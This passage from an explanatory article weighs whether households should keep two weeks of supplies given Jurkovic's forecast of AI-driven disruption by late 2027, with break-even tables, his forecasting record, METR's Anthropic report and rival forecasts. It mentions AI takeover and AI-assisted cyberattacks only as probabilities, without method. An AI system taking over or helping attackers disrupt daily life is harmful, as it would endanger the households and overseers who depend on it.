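Cash needs a separate calculation because it costs little to keep. At 4% interest, keeping $200 in a drawer costs $8 a year. If having it during a card failure would save $80 of trouble, it is worth keeping when the chance of a failure is above 10% a year. After the failures at Chase and Apple Pay in November, many people would put the chance higher than that, even if they believed nothing Jurkovic wrote about AI.

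### When the forecast changes the decision

Storms and AI-assisted attacks both count towards *p*. If *s* is the chance of needing supplies because of storms and ordinary faults, and *a* the chance of needing them because of AI, and the two are independent, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)

The next table applies this to three invented households until the end of 2027, with the break-even probability at 3%.

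| Chance from storms and ordinary faults | No added risk from AI | 1% from AI | 3% from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, on an exposed coast | 4.0%, keep supplies | 5.0%, keep | 6.9%, keep |
| 2.5%, in a town with occasional bad storms | 2.5%, don't | 3.5%, keep | 5.4%, keep |
| 0.5%, in a city with buried cables | 0.5%, don't | 1.5%, don't | 3.5%, keep |

The coastal family should keep supplies whatever it thinks of AI. The town family reaches 3% if it believes AI adds only about half a percentage point of risk. The city family needs AI to add about 2.5 points, so its decision depends on whether something like Jurkovic's forecast is right.

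The case for supplies is stronger over a longer period, because a family that rotates its tins is still protected after 2027. If the same $150 covered five years, the city family's 0.5% annual risk from other causes would add up to about 2.5%, and a 1% AI risk over the whole period would be enough to justify the purchase.

The forecast matters more for how many days of supplies to keep than for whether to keep any. Governments already recommend at least three days, so a sceptic has to decide only about the other eleven. Suppose those eleven days cost $110 and would prevent a $3,000 loss, but only in an outage longer than three days. Their break-even probability is then 3.7%, slightly higher than for the whole supply, and outages that long are much rarer than shorter ones. A sceptic in a safe city could sensibly follow the official advice and ignore the rest of Jurkovic's.

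### Jurkovic's record as a forecaster

No published forecast by Jurkovic about blackouts or shortages seems to have come due, so his record consists mainly of predictions about what AI can do, which is also what he studies professionally. He was one of eleven contributors to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a METR update on how well public models do the work of AI research. His job gives him no particular expertise in how quickly engineers can restore a water supply.

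In December 2024 he published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. His median date for it was the end of 2027, meaning that he thought it as likely to come before then as after. The post included a story of how events might go, with several dated predictions:

- By the end of June 2025, AI would score about 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic's best published result by then was about 80%, and that took extra computing power.
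- By the end of 2026, AI agents would competently do coding tasks that take people several days, and staff at AI companies would be "thoroughly freaked out". July's employee statement on pacing AI development suggests he was right about the mood.
- In late 2026, the US government would take control of the AI companies to a degree bordering on nationalisation. With less than a month of the year left, nothing close to that has happened.

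On 12 February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. He explained in an edit to the post that his figures for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that the advances had affected the real world less than he expected. On 17 November he moved the median back to around the end of 2027, provided nobody intervenes to slow development, and named METR's report on Anthropic as the main reason. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), which he posted 13 days before the letter, puts the median for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at perhaps early 2028 on the same condition.

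Jurkovic publicly moved his median two years later and then two years earlier within 2026. A forecaster should change his mind when evidence arrives, but a median that moves this much is not a firm basis for a precise probability about December 2027. If he had written to his family in March, he would presumably have given lower odds for December 2027, but his advice on food and water could have been the same.

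He has also tended to expect things sooner than other forecasters. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast was part of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2040. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a median of 2033.

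The forecasters disagreed most about how long AI would take to go from doing well on tests to doing real work. Jurkovic estimated that, at the 2024 rate of progress, AI would take about 3 months to learn to work without ready-made feedback, such as tests that show whether code runs. FutureSearch's estimate, at the same rate, was about 18 months. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained why the firm expected a later date. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed that a coding error had made one of their models' dates about nine months too early.

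All this fits Jurkovic's acknowledgement that he sees higher risks than many of his peers. It doesn't show that he is wrong, and 2028 could still turn out to be closer to the truth than 2033.

Jurkovic's estimate of the chance of nuclear war is more relevant to the supplies than anything he has written about AGI dates. In the December 2024 post, he put that chance at around 15% within ten years, mostly because of the tension that very powerful AI would create between countries. Two weeks of food and water would be very useful to people far enough from the explosions, who could stay indoors while radiation from fallout declined. The press accounts of the letter don't mention nuclear war, so it may not be part of his reasoning for the supplies.

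A commenter on the post offered Jurkovic a $10,000 bet about when superintelligence would arrive. He declined because he doubted that money would keep its value afterwards or that everyone would be alive to collect, and both are sensible reasons. The 2027 estimate will be nearly as hard to settle. Even if 20% is exactly right, there is an 80% chance of a normal Christmas, so a normal Christmas would be only weak evidence against him.

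### METR's report on Anthropic

The report that moved Jurkovic's median is about the speed of AI research and contains no estimate of the chance of a ruined Christmas. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the doubled pace of development METR found applies to well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

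The doubling is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

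Jurkovic considered such uncertainties and still called the report substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. He relied partly on a comparison by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach the present speed-up until around March 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. He added that the extrapolation could fail if the estimates are wrong, progress hits a bottleneck, the results matter less than expected, or the companies stop.

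On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, though it thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is compatible with Jurkovic's letter, because he is worried about the models of 2027. But readers cannot calculate his 5 to 20% from the findings that METR, his employer, has published.

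### What other forecasters were predicting

Of the prominent forecasters here, only Jurkovic and Paul Christiano gave odds of disruption to ordinary life. The others forecast what AI would be able to do, or whether it would kill everyone. Christiano's agreement with Jurkovic is weaker support than it looks, because METR grew out of the organisation Christiano founded.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but he changed his mind two weeks before the letter, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. On 27 November, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil argued for a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events).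 In June it reported much later dates in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines". In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord also expects a longer wait, and he warns that people use the same words to forecast very different things, as the comparison below shows.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Would supplies help if it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
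| Jurkovic | Takeover or disruption that prevents holiday celebrations at the end of 2027 | 5 to 20% | Only with the disruption |
| Christiano | AI problems stop people living normally within a year | "Maybe 20 percent" | Only with the disruption |
| Jurkovic | AI can do 95% of 2022's remote work | Median around the end of 2027, without a slowdown | Not directly |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not directly |
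| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not directly |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not directly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century | Not directly |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Likely a decade away | Not directly |
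| Geoffrey Hinton, quoted by Faisal | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% | No |

The Institute's late dates are weaker evidence against Jurkovic than they look, because it polled its panel in April and May, before the summer's hacks and METR's report. Its forecasters have also underestimated AI progress before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had. Benjamin Todd, who sits on one of the panels, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most people predicted less, but AI had reached 94% by September.

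The same forecasters were much more accurate about AI's effects. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd confirms there has been none. In his February edit, Jurkovic likewise wrote that AI had improved quickly while daily life had changed less than he had expected. The supplies advice is about daily life, so this is a good reason to discount his warning of disruption more than his dates for AGI.

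It may be less reassuring about cyberattacks. Companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and that delay keeps GDP steady, but a criminal can use a working hacking tool the same day they get it.

### What a doubter's odds would mean for the supplies

Someone who expects AGI later than Jurkovic does can roughly adjust the odds behind his advice. His median implies a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and he puts the chance of takeover or severe disruption in 2027 at 5 to 20%. If all of that danger came through AGI, the chance of takeover or severe disruption once AGI existed would be 10 to 40%. Someone who accepted that range, but gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, would have a 2027 estimate of 1 to 4%.

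Suppose again that disruption makes up about a third of each estimate and has an even chance of leaving a particular home short. The chance of needing supplies is then roughly 0.2 to 0.7% by the doubter's estimate and roughly 0.8 to 3.3% by Jurkovic's. Shorter outages that end before the holidays would raise both.

On these invented figures, the doubter in the town with occasional storms is close to the break-even point, because AI needs to add only half a percentage point to that family's chance of needing the supplies. If Jurkovic lived in the city with buried cables, even his estimate would have to be near the top of his range for two weeks of supplies to be clearly worth $150. He could also fill his containers from the tap, which would lower the cost enough to make the supplies worthwhile without any forecast of AGI.
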